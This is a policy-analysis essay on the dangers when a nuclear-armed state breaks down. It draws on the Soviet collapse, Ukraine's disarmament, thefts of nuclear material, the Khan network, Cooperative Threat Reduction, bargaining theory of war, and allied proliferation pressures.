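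A cable about loyalty oaths made the dispute worse. Troops of the joint command that had replaced the Soviet armed forces were supposed to swear allegiance to the new Commonwealth of Independent States. Their commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, sent a cable telling those in Russia to swear allegiance to Russia instead, and it also went to Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. Sokov suggests that this may have provoked Kravchuk's decree of 5 April, which put all strategic forces in Ukraine under the administrative command of its defence ministry. The cable does not seem to have caused the February halt, for which Kravchuk gave a different reason.

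In April, Russia and Ukraine settled their argument about the short-range weapons by agreeing on how to verify their dismantlement, and the transfers finished before the July deadline. Representatives of both countries checked each warhead's serial number against the logs in Moscow. As a result, Sokov notes, the accounting was more reliable for Ukraine, which distrusted Russia, than for Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had better relations with Russia.

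Poor records elsewhere later caused a scare. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council, said that a commission he had set up could find only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices. In 2004 the commission's head said it had eventually matched the records to actual weapons. Sokov finds no credible evidence that any warhead went missing, but notes that nobody seems to have compared the records with the weapons until Lebed ordered it in 1996.

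### From the Lisbon Protocol to the Budapest Memorandum

The long-range weapons raised a harder legal problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear powers, and no other member may have nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had also signed START, a treaty cutting their long-range forces by up to 40 per cent, in July 1991, but the Soviet Union ceased to exist five months later.

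Washington at first wanted Russia alone to replace the Soviet Union in START. But many of the missiles and bombers were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which could keep inspectors out or obstruct the removal of the weapons. The three states demanded to join as equal successors, but START was a treaty between nuclear powers, so accepting them risked implying that they were entitled to the weapons.

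The Lisbon Protocol, which the five governments signed on 23 May 1992, made Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine parties to START as successor states of the Soviet Union and obliged them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". At American insistence, their leaders also promised in letters to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years. The protocol did not specify who owned the weapons in the meantime.

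The three states then took quite different routes:

- Belarus, which the 1986 Chernobyl accident had contaminated badly, voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1993 without first asking for money or guarantees. Its first president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, who took office in 1994, suspended the removal of the last 18 missiles in 1995 because he expected a union with Russia. They left in November 1996.
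- Kazakhstan argued for a time that it was a "temporary" nuclear state, since the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb there in 1949. President Nursultan Nazarbayev dropped the claim in May 1992, after signing a defence treaty with Russia and while seeking a large oil investment from Chevron. Parliament approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1993.
- Ukraine's parliament ratified START in November 1993 but rejected the obligation to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the country received compensation and security guarantees.

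Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on the compensation in January 1994. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the material in the warheads, and the United States would cover the cost. Ukraine was in a weak position to hold out for more. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Ukraine's monthly inflation had reached 80 per cent in December, and a poll found that only 36 per cent of people opposed giving up the weapons.

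The guarantees were much weaker than Ukraine had wanted. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia repeated existing commitments to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about those commitments, but none promised to defend Ukraine. The English text calls the commitments "assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for "guarantees".

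Budjeryn writes that Ukraine's leaders understood this. When parliament approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty that November, it declared that it would regard a nuclear state's use of force against Ukraine's territory as extraordinary circumstances threatening the country's supreme interests. The treaty uses this wording for the right to withdraw. The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996.

### Whether the next successor state would refuse

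Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Even before Ukraine disarmed, some leaders in the region thought it was making a mistake. *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (Euromaidan Press, 2023) reports that the Georgian leader Eduard Shevardnadze told Kravchuk in talks in April 1993 that "just one nuclear missile" would have been enough to protect Ukraine's independence. A future successor state with a strong neighbour would know what happened to Ukraine.

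The lesson is less clear than it looks, because the weapons Ukraine gave up were not a working deterrent. It could not arm the warheads, and the missiles could not reach Moscow. Keeping them would have meant months or years of work on the control system while Russia watched, the West isolated Ukraine and its economy collapsed. Russia might have attacked during that time. It is impossible to know whether Ukraine would have been safer in 2014 if it had survived all this, though it may well have been.

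Ukraine also had little choice of partners. The United States dominated world politics in the early 1990s. It agreed with Russia that only Russia should keep the weapons, and it made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a test of each new state's good behaviour. Sokov thinks such outside control is possible only when one or two powers dominate. Where several great powers compete, he expects a nuclear state that broke up to leave several nuclear-armed successors. One power might protect a successor that another was trying to disarm. If the broken state's former allies were also building nuclear weapons, a successor's refusal to disarm would stand out less.

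A break-up of the United States would remove the government that applied most of the pressure in 1992. Its successor states would also be richer and technically stronger than Ukraine was, and some would have missile fields or submarine bases. But no single region has everything a nuclear power needs. The main design laboratories are in New Mexico and California, while the plutonium pits and the submarine ports are in other states. A successor could probably keep its inherited warheads working for some years but might struggle to replace them.

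If China broke up, its centralised storage might leave one successor state with most of the warheads and the others with launchers and bases but few warheads.

The next successor state would probably bargain harder than Ukraine did. It might demand a binding defence treaty or foreign troops on its soil before it gave anything up, and keep some warheads until the treaty or troops were in place. That would lengthen the period in which nobody is sure who controls the weapons, even if the state eventually gave up all its warheads.

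### Disarming before the handover

South Africa avoided the problem by disarming before its change of government. The apartheid government dismantled the six bombs it had built around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, three years before the election that ended white rule. The naval strategist James Holmes, in *What Happens to Russia’s Nuclear Weapons if a Civil War Breaks Out?*, says the aim was to keep the post-apartheid government from inheriting an arsenal. In 1993, President F. W. de Klerk instead cited the end of the Cold War and the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. Both may have played a part, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

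South Africa's method of disarming before a change of power works only if the government expects the change. De Klerk's government still controlled the whole country, had only six weapons to dismantle and no longer feared invasion. The United States has more than 5,000 warheads and takes years to dismantle those it has retired. Fear of its own collapse would probably not lead either the United States or China to disarm, especially while the other was still armed.

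Dismantling bombs also leaves their nuclear material behind. Bunn reports that South Africa still stored hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at Pelindaba when two teams of armed men attacked the site in 2007. One team got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the intrusion detectors and shot a worker in the emergency control centre. Both teams got away, and the site's security forces never engaged them.

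### When thieves took uranium and plutonium

Stolen material is easier to hide than a stolen warhead, and a buyer does not need codes to use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed 18 incidents of stolen or lost highly enriched uranium or plutonium from 1993 to 2007, all confirmed by the countries concerned. The totals below come from that list, as reproduced by Bunn. Most of the dates are those of seizures or arrests, so those thefts happened earlier.

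| Period | Incidents | Of which accidental losses | Highly enriched uranium | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | 10 | 0 | 7.57 kg | 370 g |
| 1996–2007 | 8 | 3 | 0.31 kg | less than 1 g |

All three cases involving more than a kilogram fall in the earlier period. Police recovered 3 kilograms of uranium in St Petersburg in March 1994, 2.7 kilograms in Prague that December and 1.7 kilograms in Moscow in June 1995. Together, these amounts are well below the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA uses as its benchmark for a bomb. Five of the 15 deliberate thefts involved less than a gram, but smugglers often offer a small sample and claim to have more.

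Bunn argues that the main cause of such thefts is complacency, meaning the belief that terrorists could not build a bomb or that existing security is good enough, rather than political turmoil. He supports this with the history of the United States, a stable country that often guarded its material badly. Until 1970 the government had no rules on how private companies should protect bomb material. A plant in New York state with enough plutonium for many bombs had one guard by day and none at night. Hundreds of kilograms of uranium disappeared from a Pennsylvania plant in the 1960s, and Bunn thinks its managers probably stole it for Israel.

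Bunn describes how alarming events, such as the attack on the Munich Olympics in 1972 and those of 11 September 2001, repeatedly led to reforms, after which standards slowly slipped again. In 1996 the Department of Energy reported that it could not account for 2.8 tonnes of plutonium. Bunn thinks that nobody stole it and that most of the gap came from waste and bad measurements, but he admits that the records are too poor for anyone ever to be sure.

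This is good evidence that stable countries can be careless, but it doesn't explain the dates on the IAEA's list. Excluding the three accidental losses, the list has 10 cases in the first three years and 5 in the following twelve, so the annual rate was eight times as high just after the Soviet collapse. If complacency were the main cause, it would have had to rise sharply around 1992 and fall after 1995, but the weaknesses in Soviet accounting were much older.

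Bunn strengthens the pattern by adding three thefts missing from the IAEA's list, a well-documented one in 1992 and two from Russian naval facilities in 1993. However, some cases were connected, including two seizures of plutonium in Munich in the summer of 1994. Police may also have looked harder in those years, and smugglers may have become better at avoiding them later. These problems could explain part of an eightfold difference, but probably not all of it.

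Sokov explains the timing better. The Soviet system protected nuclear material mainly against foreign spies and commandos. Theft by employees was less of a concern, because a thief had no one to sell to and could not take the material abroad. In 1992 Russia freed prices, opened its borders and let inflation wipe out the salaries and savings of people in the weapons industry. Employees could now imagine selling uranium for a fortune, and the controls were not designed to stop them.

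In 1992, for example, Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from the fuel-production plant where he worked in Podolsk, near Moscow. He had read that such material was worth a lot of money. Over five months he took 50 to 70 grams at a time while his colleagues were out smoking, which would have required more than twenty thefts. The accountants noticed none of them because each amount was within the loss they allowed for in normal production. The gates had no radiation detectors. Smirnov kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony. Police caught him by accident when he ran into three friends at the railway station just as officers were arresting them for something else.

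Bunn is right if turmoil means crowds, coups and divided armies. Nobody is known to have stolen bomb material during the coup of August 1991 or the evacuation from Baku. But the economic shock that followed was part of the same breakdown, and it seems to have led to thefts that exploited an old weakness. The danger to material may therefore peak a year or more after the political crisis, when foreign governments have begun to relax.

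Sokov expects other nuclear states to be less vulnerable in this respect, with North Korea the most obvious exception. American and Chinese employees already live in market economies and can travel, so a breakdown would not suddenly create those temptations, but it could still leave guards unpaid. The US Department of Energy was spending about $1.8 billion a year on security when Bunn wrote, and a government that had lost control of its revenue might not be able to sustain that spending. Holmes adds that hospitals and power plants hold radioactive substances that are guarded much less heavily than warheads. Someone could use these to contaminate part of a city, though not to cause a nuclear explosion.

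### Weapons scientists and the A. Q. Khan network

A government that acquires stolen uranium also needs people who know how to turn it into a weapon. In the early 1990s Western governments feared that unpaid Soviet scientists would take jobs in countries such as Iran and North Korea. About a decade after the Soviet collapse, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber asked 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Their paper, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), reported that about 20 per cent said they would.

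The fifth of respondents who would consider a job abroad might not have taken one, and many might have done harmless research there. Others may have hidden their willingness from an interviewer. Even a much lower percentage would be worrying, because a weapons programme needs only a few people with the right skills.

Ball and Gerber also found that scientists who had received Western research grants were less likely to consider such work. This suggests that the grants helped, although the scientists who won them may already have had better prospects at home.

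Weapons knowledge can also spread through documents. Sokov mentions an unconfirmed report that in December 1991 an institute in Kharkiv, Ukraine, asked a Russian weapons laboratory for its manuals on maintaining and refurbishing warheads, and received them. The two had worked together for decades, and the laboratory apparently treated the request as routine. When a state breaks up, people may keep helping colleagues who now work for a foreign state.

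The worst known case of such trade came from Pakistan, which had not broken down. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led the country's uranium enrichment programme, ran a network that sold the technology abroad, including the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Its customers included North Korea, Libya and Iran, which told the IAEA that its dealings with the network began in 1987 and continued until at least 1995. Giles points out in Sokolski and Tertrais that Pakistan was guarding its weapons while designs and production equipment were leaving the country.

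Accounts differ on how much the army knew. Khan said that its leaders knew about and supported his help to Iran and North Korea, while Pervez Musharraf, the former military ruler, denied that the army knew anything about it. Feroz Khan, who helped manage the weapons programme, stresses that the network operated before the army created a proper oversight body. Giles finds it hard to understand why such a powerful army believed, until about 1998, that it had no authority over the scientists. Either way, the government wanted a bomb quickly, so it had given a few scientists large budgets, secrecy and freedom from inspection.

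The Khan network probably did more to spread nuclear weapons than all the thefts on the IAEA's list. It gave governments a way to make their own material, while the thieves had a few kilograms and often no buyer. Weak oversight was enough to allow this, even though the state had not broken down. A breakdown would weaken oversight across a whole nuclear industry at once and give many more people a reason to sell. Some AI researchers might also leave, but weapons scientists know specific secrets that a few foreign governments have sought for decades.

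### What Cooperative Threat Reduction did

The main American response to the Soviet collapse was Cooperative Threat Reduction, also called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it. Congress passed the law in November 1991, before the Soviet Union formally ended, and provided $400 million a year from the defence budget. The money paid for dismantling and securing weapons and for converting military industry to civilian work. Budjeryn notes that a report from a Harvard research centre strongly influenced the senators, which supports Giles's view that outside organisations can do planning that governments avoid.

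The sums for individual countries were small compared with the problem. The United States earmarked $175 million for Ukraine in 1992. It made $120 million available to Belarus but had committed only $77 million by the end of 1996, partly because relations with Lukashenka had soured. A separate and much larger deal, Megatons to Megawatts, ran from 1993 to 2013. Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of uranium from Soviet weapons into fuel for power stations, which the United States bought for some $17 billion.

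By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left, and the last missile silo in Ukraine was gone by 2001. American teams also secretly removed about 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Kazakhstan, more than sixty times the uranium in all the incidents on the IAEA's list combined.

The programme deserves only part of the credit. Belarus would have disarmed without it, and the short-range weapons left Ukraine before much of the money arrived. Russia's guarding of nuclear material improved over many years, so better security can explain only part of the fall in thefts after 1995. The programme's clearest contribution was to pay for work that poor governments had agreed to do but could not afford, which was very good value at a few hundred million dollars a year.

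### Why the same help might not be available again

Cooperative Threat Reduction depended on governments that wanted help and controlled the sites where the work took place. Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus argued about money and status, but each had a recognised government, and none was at war with another. In a civil war, an outsider would have to choose whose permission to ask. If it supplied fences and vehicles for one side's warhead stores, the other side would see this as military aid to its enemy.

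The programme also needed a rich outsider that the recipients trusted enough to accept its help. If the United States broke down, the country that paid for the programme would itself need help. The European Union, Japan or China could afford several times what Congress spent, but a trusted helper would be harder to find. Few American officers would let Chinese specialists near their warheads, for example. Britain is the most plausible helper because it already shares missile and warhead technology with the United States, but it is much smaller and might have to work with two rival American governments.

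If China broke down, the United States would still have the money and experience to help, but the Chinese authorities would probably see it as the country most likely to attack the weapons it was offering to protect. China keeps the locations of its warheads secret to make up for having relatively few, and Giles notes that it has repeatedly turned down American offers to exchange more information. Similarly, Peter Feaver argues that Pakistani officials would be likely to suspect that safety assistance was a cover for locating and disabling their arsenal. Russia might be more acceptable to some Chinese factions, but it is poorer than the United States and would have its own interests on the border.

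Some kinds of help need less trust because they don't require a foreigner to see a warhead. Outsiders could pay guards' salaries through a neutral bank, buy surplus uranium, offer research grants to scientists or supply locks and detectors for local staff to install. But someone in the broken state still has to accept the offer and decide who gets the money, which is difficult while two governments claim authority over the same guards.

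## How rivals and allies would react to the breakdown

Foreign governments that could not help, or whose help nobody would accept, would still have to protect themselves. Rivals might attack, intervene or stand back, and allies might build weapons of their own. Their choices would depend on how they judged the balance of power. A breakdown would change that balance and make it harder to judge.

### Why states fight when war costs both of them

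In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments ever fight, given how destructive wars are. He imagined two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Because war destroys value, there should almost always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

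Fearon gives two main reasons why governments still fail to reach such deals. One is that they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both players are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Sharing what they know would reveal the mistake, but each side has reasons to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not have explained why its chances were better than Russia thought without revealing how it meant to fight.

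In a breakdown, even the government may not know which of its units will obey, and foreign governments would discount its reassurances.

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, in which two parties cannot strike a bargain because one cannot credibly promise to keep it. This can lead to a preventive attack, made to stop an opponent from becoming more dangerous. Robert Powell (2006), not the Powell who studied coup-proofing, extended Fearon's work and traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A breakdown could produce two such shifts, one when the state falls apart and another when it recovers.

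A two-year version of Fearon's example shows how this works. Suppose two countries divide $100 this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. One country is in turmoil, so its rival would have an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only 50 per cent next year, when the country will have recovered. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × $200 − $20 = $140 to the rival, where $20 is its cost of fighting. The weakened country can offer the rival the whole $100 this year, but next year it will only have to offer $30, which is what the rival could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most $130, so the rival attacks. A promise of $50 next year would prevent the war, but the recovered country would have no reason to keep it.

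The table shows how the rival's choice changes with the cost of war.

| Cost of war to the rival | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $140 | $130 |
| $40 | $120 | $110 |
| $60 | $100 | $100 |
| $80 | $80 | $100 |
| $200 | −$40 | $100 |

Above $60, the rival does better by waiting. The harm to an attacker from nuclear retaliation could far outweigh the value of anything in dispute, so a working arsenal should deter a preventive attack even if the country is otherwise very weak. The arsenal deters less if the rival concludes that nobody in the broken state can order retaliation.

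### Walt on revolution and war

Stephen Walt argues in *Revolution and War* (2013, first published in 1996) that after a revolution, governments are much worse at calculating the odds, which Fearon's model assumes they do rationally. Upheaval makes a country's strength hard to measure, and each side tends to exaggerate the other's hostility. Each also overestimates how vulnerable both sides are, so force seems necessary and likely to work quickly. Walt calls this a "bizarre combination of optimism and paranoia" in *The Road to War* (The University of Chicago Magazine, 1996).

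Exiles add to the confusion by telling foreign governments that the new regime is weak. These governments also struggle to judge whether the revolution will spread, because a few foreign sympathisers might be the start of a movement or an isolated group of fanatics. Walt's examples of revolutions followed by war are France in 1792, Russia in 1918, China in 1950 and Iran in 1980. Iraq attacked Iran partly because it feared subversion. The war lasted eight years and caused about a million casualties.

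The American, Mexican and Turkish revolutions did not lead to major wars, which Walt attributes partly to less expansionist ideologies. The 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe did not either, since the new leaders mostly wanted to join the West. Walt's theory therefore fits some forms of breakdown better than others. If two generals fight over the same office, foreigners may have no ideology to fear, but they could still misjudge the country's strength.

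### How often outsiders exploit a civil war

Walt studied a handful of revolutions, but in *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz examined thousands of pairs of states between 1946 and 2001. They counted militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In a given year, 4.3 per cent of pairs began a dispute if at least one state was in a civil war, compared with 2.1 per cent if neither was. After controlling for influences such as distance, trade and relative power, they still found that a civil war raised the probability of a dispute by 50 to 80 per cent.

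To test whether rivals were exploiting weakness, the researchers looked into what 431 of the disputes were about. Around 40 per cent came directly from the civil war. Either a foreign state helped the rebels, the government struck at rebels or their supporters abroad, or the fighting spilled over a border. Without such cases, the rate for countries in civil war fell to just over 2 per cent, about the same as for countries at peace. Civil wars therefore did not lead to a net increase in disputes about unrelated matters, such as old territorial claims.

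Gleditsch and colleagues point out that some rivals may still have seized an opportunity, while others held back enough to cancel this out. *Connecting international and domestic dots* also complicates the result, reporting that civil conflict gives states an incentive to settle their international claims, whether peacefully or by force.

These findings are the best evidence against the idea that rivals automatically take advantage of a breakdown. But few of the civil wars took place in nuclear-armed states, and many of the disputes fell well short of war. The results also give outsiders reason to fear the broken state, because states in civil war started disputes more than twice as often as other states.

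Since the 1991 Soviet coup, the closest test involving a large nuclear arsenal has been the Wagner mutiny of June 2023, when Russia's opponents deliberately stayed out. Kim, Madhani and Knickmeyer (2023), in *Biden denies any U.S. or NATO involvement in Wagner rebellion*, report that President Joe Biden and allied leaders agreed to give Vladimir Putin "no excuse to blame this on the West". According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023), which relays the American broadcaster's reporting, allies warned Ukraine not to strike military targets inside Russia during the mutiny. American officials privately told Moscow that they were not involved and urged it to keep its nuclear weapons secure.

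The restraint had limits. Biden promised Ukraine continued support whatever happened in Russia, and Ukraine remained free to exploit the confusion on its own territory. The mutiny shows that nuclear weapons can make rivals cautious at the start of a crisis, but it lasted only about 22 hours, so it doesn't show how long rivals would have stayed cautious if Russia had split.

### Mistaking internal precautions for an attack

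Even a rival that wants to stay out of the crisis has to watch the nuclear forces of the state that is breaking down. A government that fears a mutiny might move warheads, send submarines to sea or take its leaders to a bunker. It might take the same steps before a nuclear attack, so a foreign government could have misread the Soviet alert of August 1991 as preparation for one.

The government could explain that the movements were precautions, but it would say the same if it were planning to strike. Fearon describes a similar problem in July 1914. The German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and three days later Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff, so its words had little effect.

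Actions that would put an attacker at a disadvantage are more convincing. A government could leave its bombers unarmed or keep its submarines in port, where satellites can see them. But these actions make the weapons easier to destroy, and a faction that feared its domestic opponents might refuse to disarm its bombers or keep its submarines in port.

Direct communication helped during the Wagner revolt in 2023. AFP's *US talked with Russia over security during Wagner revolt* (2023) reports that American diplomats discussed security with their Russian counterparts in "real time". Each government still had a single foreign ministry and chain of command. If a state split into two rival governments that gave contradictory explanations of a convoy, other states would have to guess which one controlled it.

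The rival's precautions add to the danger. If it raises its alert level in response, the broken state may conclude that an attack is coming and disperse more weapons. This can happen even if neither side wants a war, so the evidence that rivals rarely exploit civil wars offers little reassurance. The rival would probably help most by delaying visible changes to its forces, although its military would find this hard to accept if the broken state's warheads were moving.

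### Taking advantage over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, and the United States is the country most likely to help defend it. If the United States broke down, Chinese leaders might face the same choice as in the two-year example, because their opponent would be weak but might recover. The figures from Gleditsch and colleagues are less relevant here because they measure disputes between a country in civil war and other states, and China would be attacking Taiwan, not the United States itself.

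Beijing might still hold back for several reasons. An invasion of Taiwan would probably take months to prepare, and a coup or disputed succession could be over by then. China also could not know in advance whether American forces in the Pacific would fight. They might do so on the orders of one claimant, or because their commanders believed the old policy still applied. A war could also cut off the Taiwanese chips that Chinese and American industries depend on.

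A blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island would be quicker than an invasion of Taiwan and easier to reverse. China might also prefer gains with less risk of war, such as sabotaging an American AI project while U.S. security services were distracted. A long American civil war would be much more dangerous for Taiwan than a coup, because it would give China time to prepare and learn which American units could still fight.

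If China broke down instead, its leaders might attack Taiwan to unite the country behind them, though the evidence for such diversionary wars is weak. Gleditsch and colleagues classed the 1958 crisis over Taiwan as a possible diversion because it coincided with fighting in Tibet, but thought Chinese leaders probably had no such motive. A split army would also struggle to invade Taiwan, because invasions of this kind are among the most difficult military operations. Missile attacks would need far fewer loyal units, so they seem a more realistic danger.

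### Sending troops to secure the weapons

Foreign governments might also send soldiers to keep warheads out of the wrong hands. American planners and academics have thought about this most for North Korea and Pakistan. In 2011 Bruce Bennett and Jennifer Lind estimated that stabilising North Korea after a collapse would require 260,000 to 400,000 ground troops, even under fairly optimistic assumptions. These troops would police the country, control its borders and disarm its army, as well as find weapons of mass destruction. South Korea could supply many of the soldiers, but Chinese troops might enter from the north at the same time.

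Frederick Kagan and Michael O'Hanlon wrote in 2007 that, by rules of thumb, stabilising a country of Pakistan's size would take more than a million troops, beyond what the United States and its allies could provide. They considered a more limited operation by special forces to secure the nuclear weapons. Ideally, the nuclear material would be moved to somewhere like New Mexico, but they doubted that even friendly Pakistanis would agree. They thought it more realistic to keep the material at a guarded site inside Pakistan, with elite Pakistani troops in charge and foreign soldiers supporting and watching them.

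Plans for China are rarer. *China after Communism*, edited by Miles Yu (2025), has nine chapters on what the United States should do if the Communist Party fell. Yu advised Secretary of State Mike Pompeo on China during the first Trump administration and now directs the China Center at the Hudson Institute, a think tank that promotes American leadership. Another contributor, Gordon Chang, published *The Coming Collapse of China* in 2001. Four chapters are anonymous. Most of the contributors strongly oppose the Communist Party, so their proposals are better evidence of what some American hawks want than of what Washington plans.

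One anonymous author describes how American special operations forces could help a provisional Chinese government. The United States would send about 20 of these troops each to its embassy in Beijing and four consulates. Other teams would accompany Chinese army and missile units to secure the most important weapons sites. As a last resort, troops based outside China would raid sites and disable the weapons. Ryan Clarke, a biosecurity specialist, would destroy laboratories that he believes are part of a Chinese biological weapons programme, rather than put them under new management. China denies having such a programme.

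The initial deployment would be about 100 soldiers, compared with the hundreds of thousands in the North Korean estimate. A force that small makes sense only if the Chinese army stays largely intact and cooperates. But a united Chinese army could guard its own warheads, and a divided one might disagree about whether the Americans were there to help or to invade. Foreign raids to disable warheads would be dangerous in either case, because the guards would see them as the start of a disarming attack and might try to use the weapons before losing them.

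The anonymous author also wants the United States to begin a covert influence campaign long before any collapse, partly to create distrust between the Communist Party and the army. Yu presents the collection as an exercise in possibilities, but this proposal is an attempt to weaken the government and could help cause the split that would endanger the warheads.

Arnaud Bertrand (2025), in *China after Communism, preparing for a post-CCP China*, calls the collection "colonialism on steroids" and says its contributors have forgotten China's humiliation by foreign powers in the nineteenth century. Bertrand, an entrepreneur who writes sympathetically about China's government, exaggerates when he describes the small American deployments as a military occupation. The anonymous author discusses the humiliation at length and wants Washington to work through Chinese authorities. But Bertrand is right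 that the proposals go well beyond preparing for an emergency. The Sunday Guardian, an Indian newspaper that was more respectful of Yu, still described the work as almost a guide to dismantling the Communist Party and expected it to anger Beijing.

Foreign forces could not plausibly carry out a comparable operation in the United States, because the country has too many warheads and too much territory. Other countries would have to rely on American guards or try to influence the faction that commanded them.

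### How Beijing might interpret plans for its collapse

Chinese leaders already suspect that the United States wants to overthrow them. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment researcher formerly based in Beijing, traces this suspicion in speeches, military texts and conversations with Chinese experts. He does not endorse it.

China's leaders believe the United States will try to hold China back whatever policies China adopts. They expect Washington to grow more desperate as China catches up, and think it might start a war or incite a "colour revolution", their term for a popular uprising they believe foreigners have organised. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly told them that hostility to China was at its worst since the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and advised preparing for an armed confrontation with the United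 States.

Zhao argues that these fears help explain why China is building more nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders see the weapons as a way to deter attacks and to make Washington accept their political system. In Chinese military writings, strategic weapons even have a role in creating a good "internal and external environment". In March 2021, as relations with the West worsened, Xi Jinping told the armed forces to speed up building the country's strategic deterrent.

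If Zhao is right, Chinese leaders who faced mass protests or a rebellious general would probably suspect American involvement. They might then raise the readiness of their nuclear forces to warn the United States to stay out. Published plans for securing Chinese warheads after a collapse, or unusual movements by American special forces, would make this suspicion look more reasonable.

Leaders may instead blame foreigners mainly because it is useful. Western governments tried to stay out of the Wagner mutiny, but Putin said afterwards that Russia's enemies, including Ukraine's "Western patrons", had hoped it would succeed. Kim and colleagues quote Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, as saying that Putin had made such accusations before to reduce support for challenges to his rule. A leader who knows the accusation is false has less reason to prepare for a foreign attack.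 But the officers who would interpret warnings from radar and satellites may believe it.

This complicates Gregory Giles's suggestion that independent organisations should plan for the collapse of nuclear states. The Hudson Institute is independent, but its editor is a former government adviser, and Beijing may not see much difference between his plans and Washington's. Without plans, however, everyone would have to improvise, which is also dangerous. It would be safer to keep plans for protecting warheads separate from any discussion of who should govern China, and to apply the same principles to every nuclear state, including the United States. Such plans would probably add little to Beijing's suspicions in normal times, but they could add more in a crisis, when officials would be looking for proof.

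### Allies that lose their protector

An American breakdown would also affect the countries that rely on extended deterrence, a nuclear state's promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Allies have long worried that the United States might abandon them. In a breakdown, nobody could speak for the United States with enough authority to reassure them.

South Korea has the strongest public support for building its own nuclear weapons. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, about 76 per cent of respondents were in favour, but only about a third of the South Korean experts and officials whom CSIS surveyed in 2024 were. Many of the usual objections concern American sanctions or damage to the alliance, and these would lose most of their force if the United States broke down. Washington pressed South Korea to give up a secret weapons programme in the 1970s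 and did the same to Taiwan in 1988. In November 2025 it agreed to support a process towards South Korean uranium enrichment for civilian use, which could eventually shorten the path to a bomb.

Japan is technically closer to a bomb but politically more reluctant to build one. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of which is in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so even the eight or nine tonnes in Japan could make about a thousand. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government then reaffirmed its long-standing policy against them. Public opposition is still strong, but it developed under American protection and might weaken without it.

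European countries could turn to France and Britain, which already have nuclear weapons. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate on using the French arsenal to protect other European countries, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should explore its own nuclear options. In July France and Britain declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. An American breakdown would make British protection less reliable, because Britain draws its Trident missiles from a shared stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. The French arsenal does not depend on the United States, but France designed it to protect only itself.

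A country that decided to build nuclear weapons would be vulnerable while it built them. Even Japan or South Korea would probably need a year or more to produce a small force that could survive an attack. North Korea, China or Russia might see a reason to strike before that force was ready. This is the preventive motive from Fearon's account, and here the target would have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An ally might therefore work in secret or stop just short of assembling a bomb.

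After a long American breakdown, these pressures would likely lead more countries to build nuclear weapons, most likely starting with South Korea. A brief crisis that ended with a recognised president might only strengthen existing demands for a backup to American protection. A Chinese breakdown would do much less to spread nuclear weapons, because China's only treaty ally, North Korea, already has them.

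### AI-aided tracking and the temptation to strike

Submarines and mobile missiles deter an attack because an enemy can't be sure of finding them all. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and computing were making nuclear forces much easier to find. AI could make them easier still to find by searching satellite images, radio signals and underwater recordings far faster than human analysts. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned in 2018 that AI could be destabilising even if it worked badly, because a state that feared tracking might put its forces on higher alert. Both studies predate today's AI systems, so they are limited evidence of how well such tracking works now.

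A disorganised state's nuclear forces might be easier to track. Poorly maintained submarines make more noise, soldiers may be careless with their phones, and defectors can reveal hiding places. But disorder could also make tracking harder, because AI systems trained on normal patrols and exercises may perform worse when units scatter, stop communicating or follow a local commander's orders.

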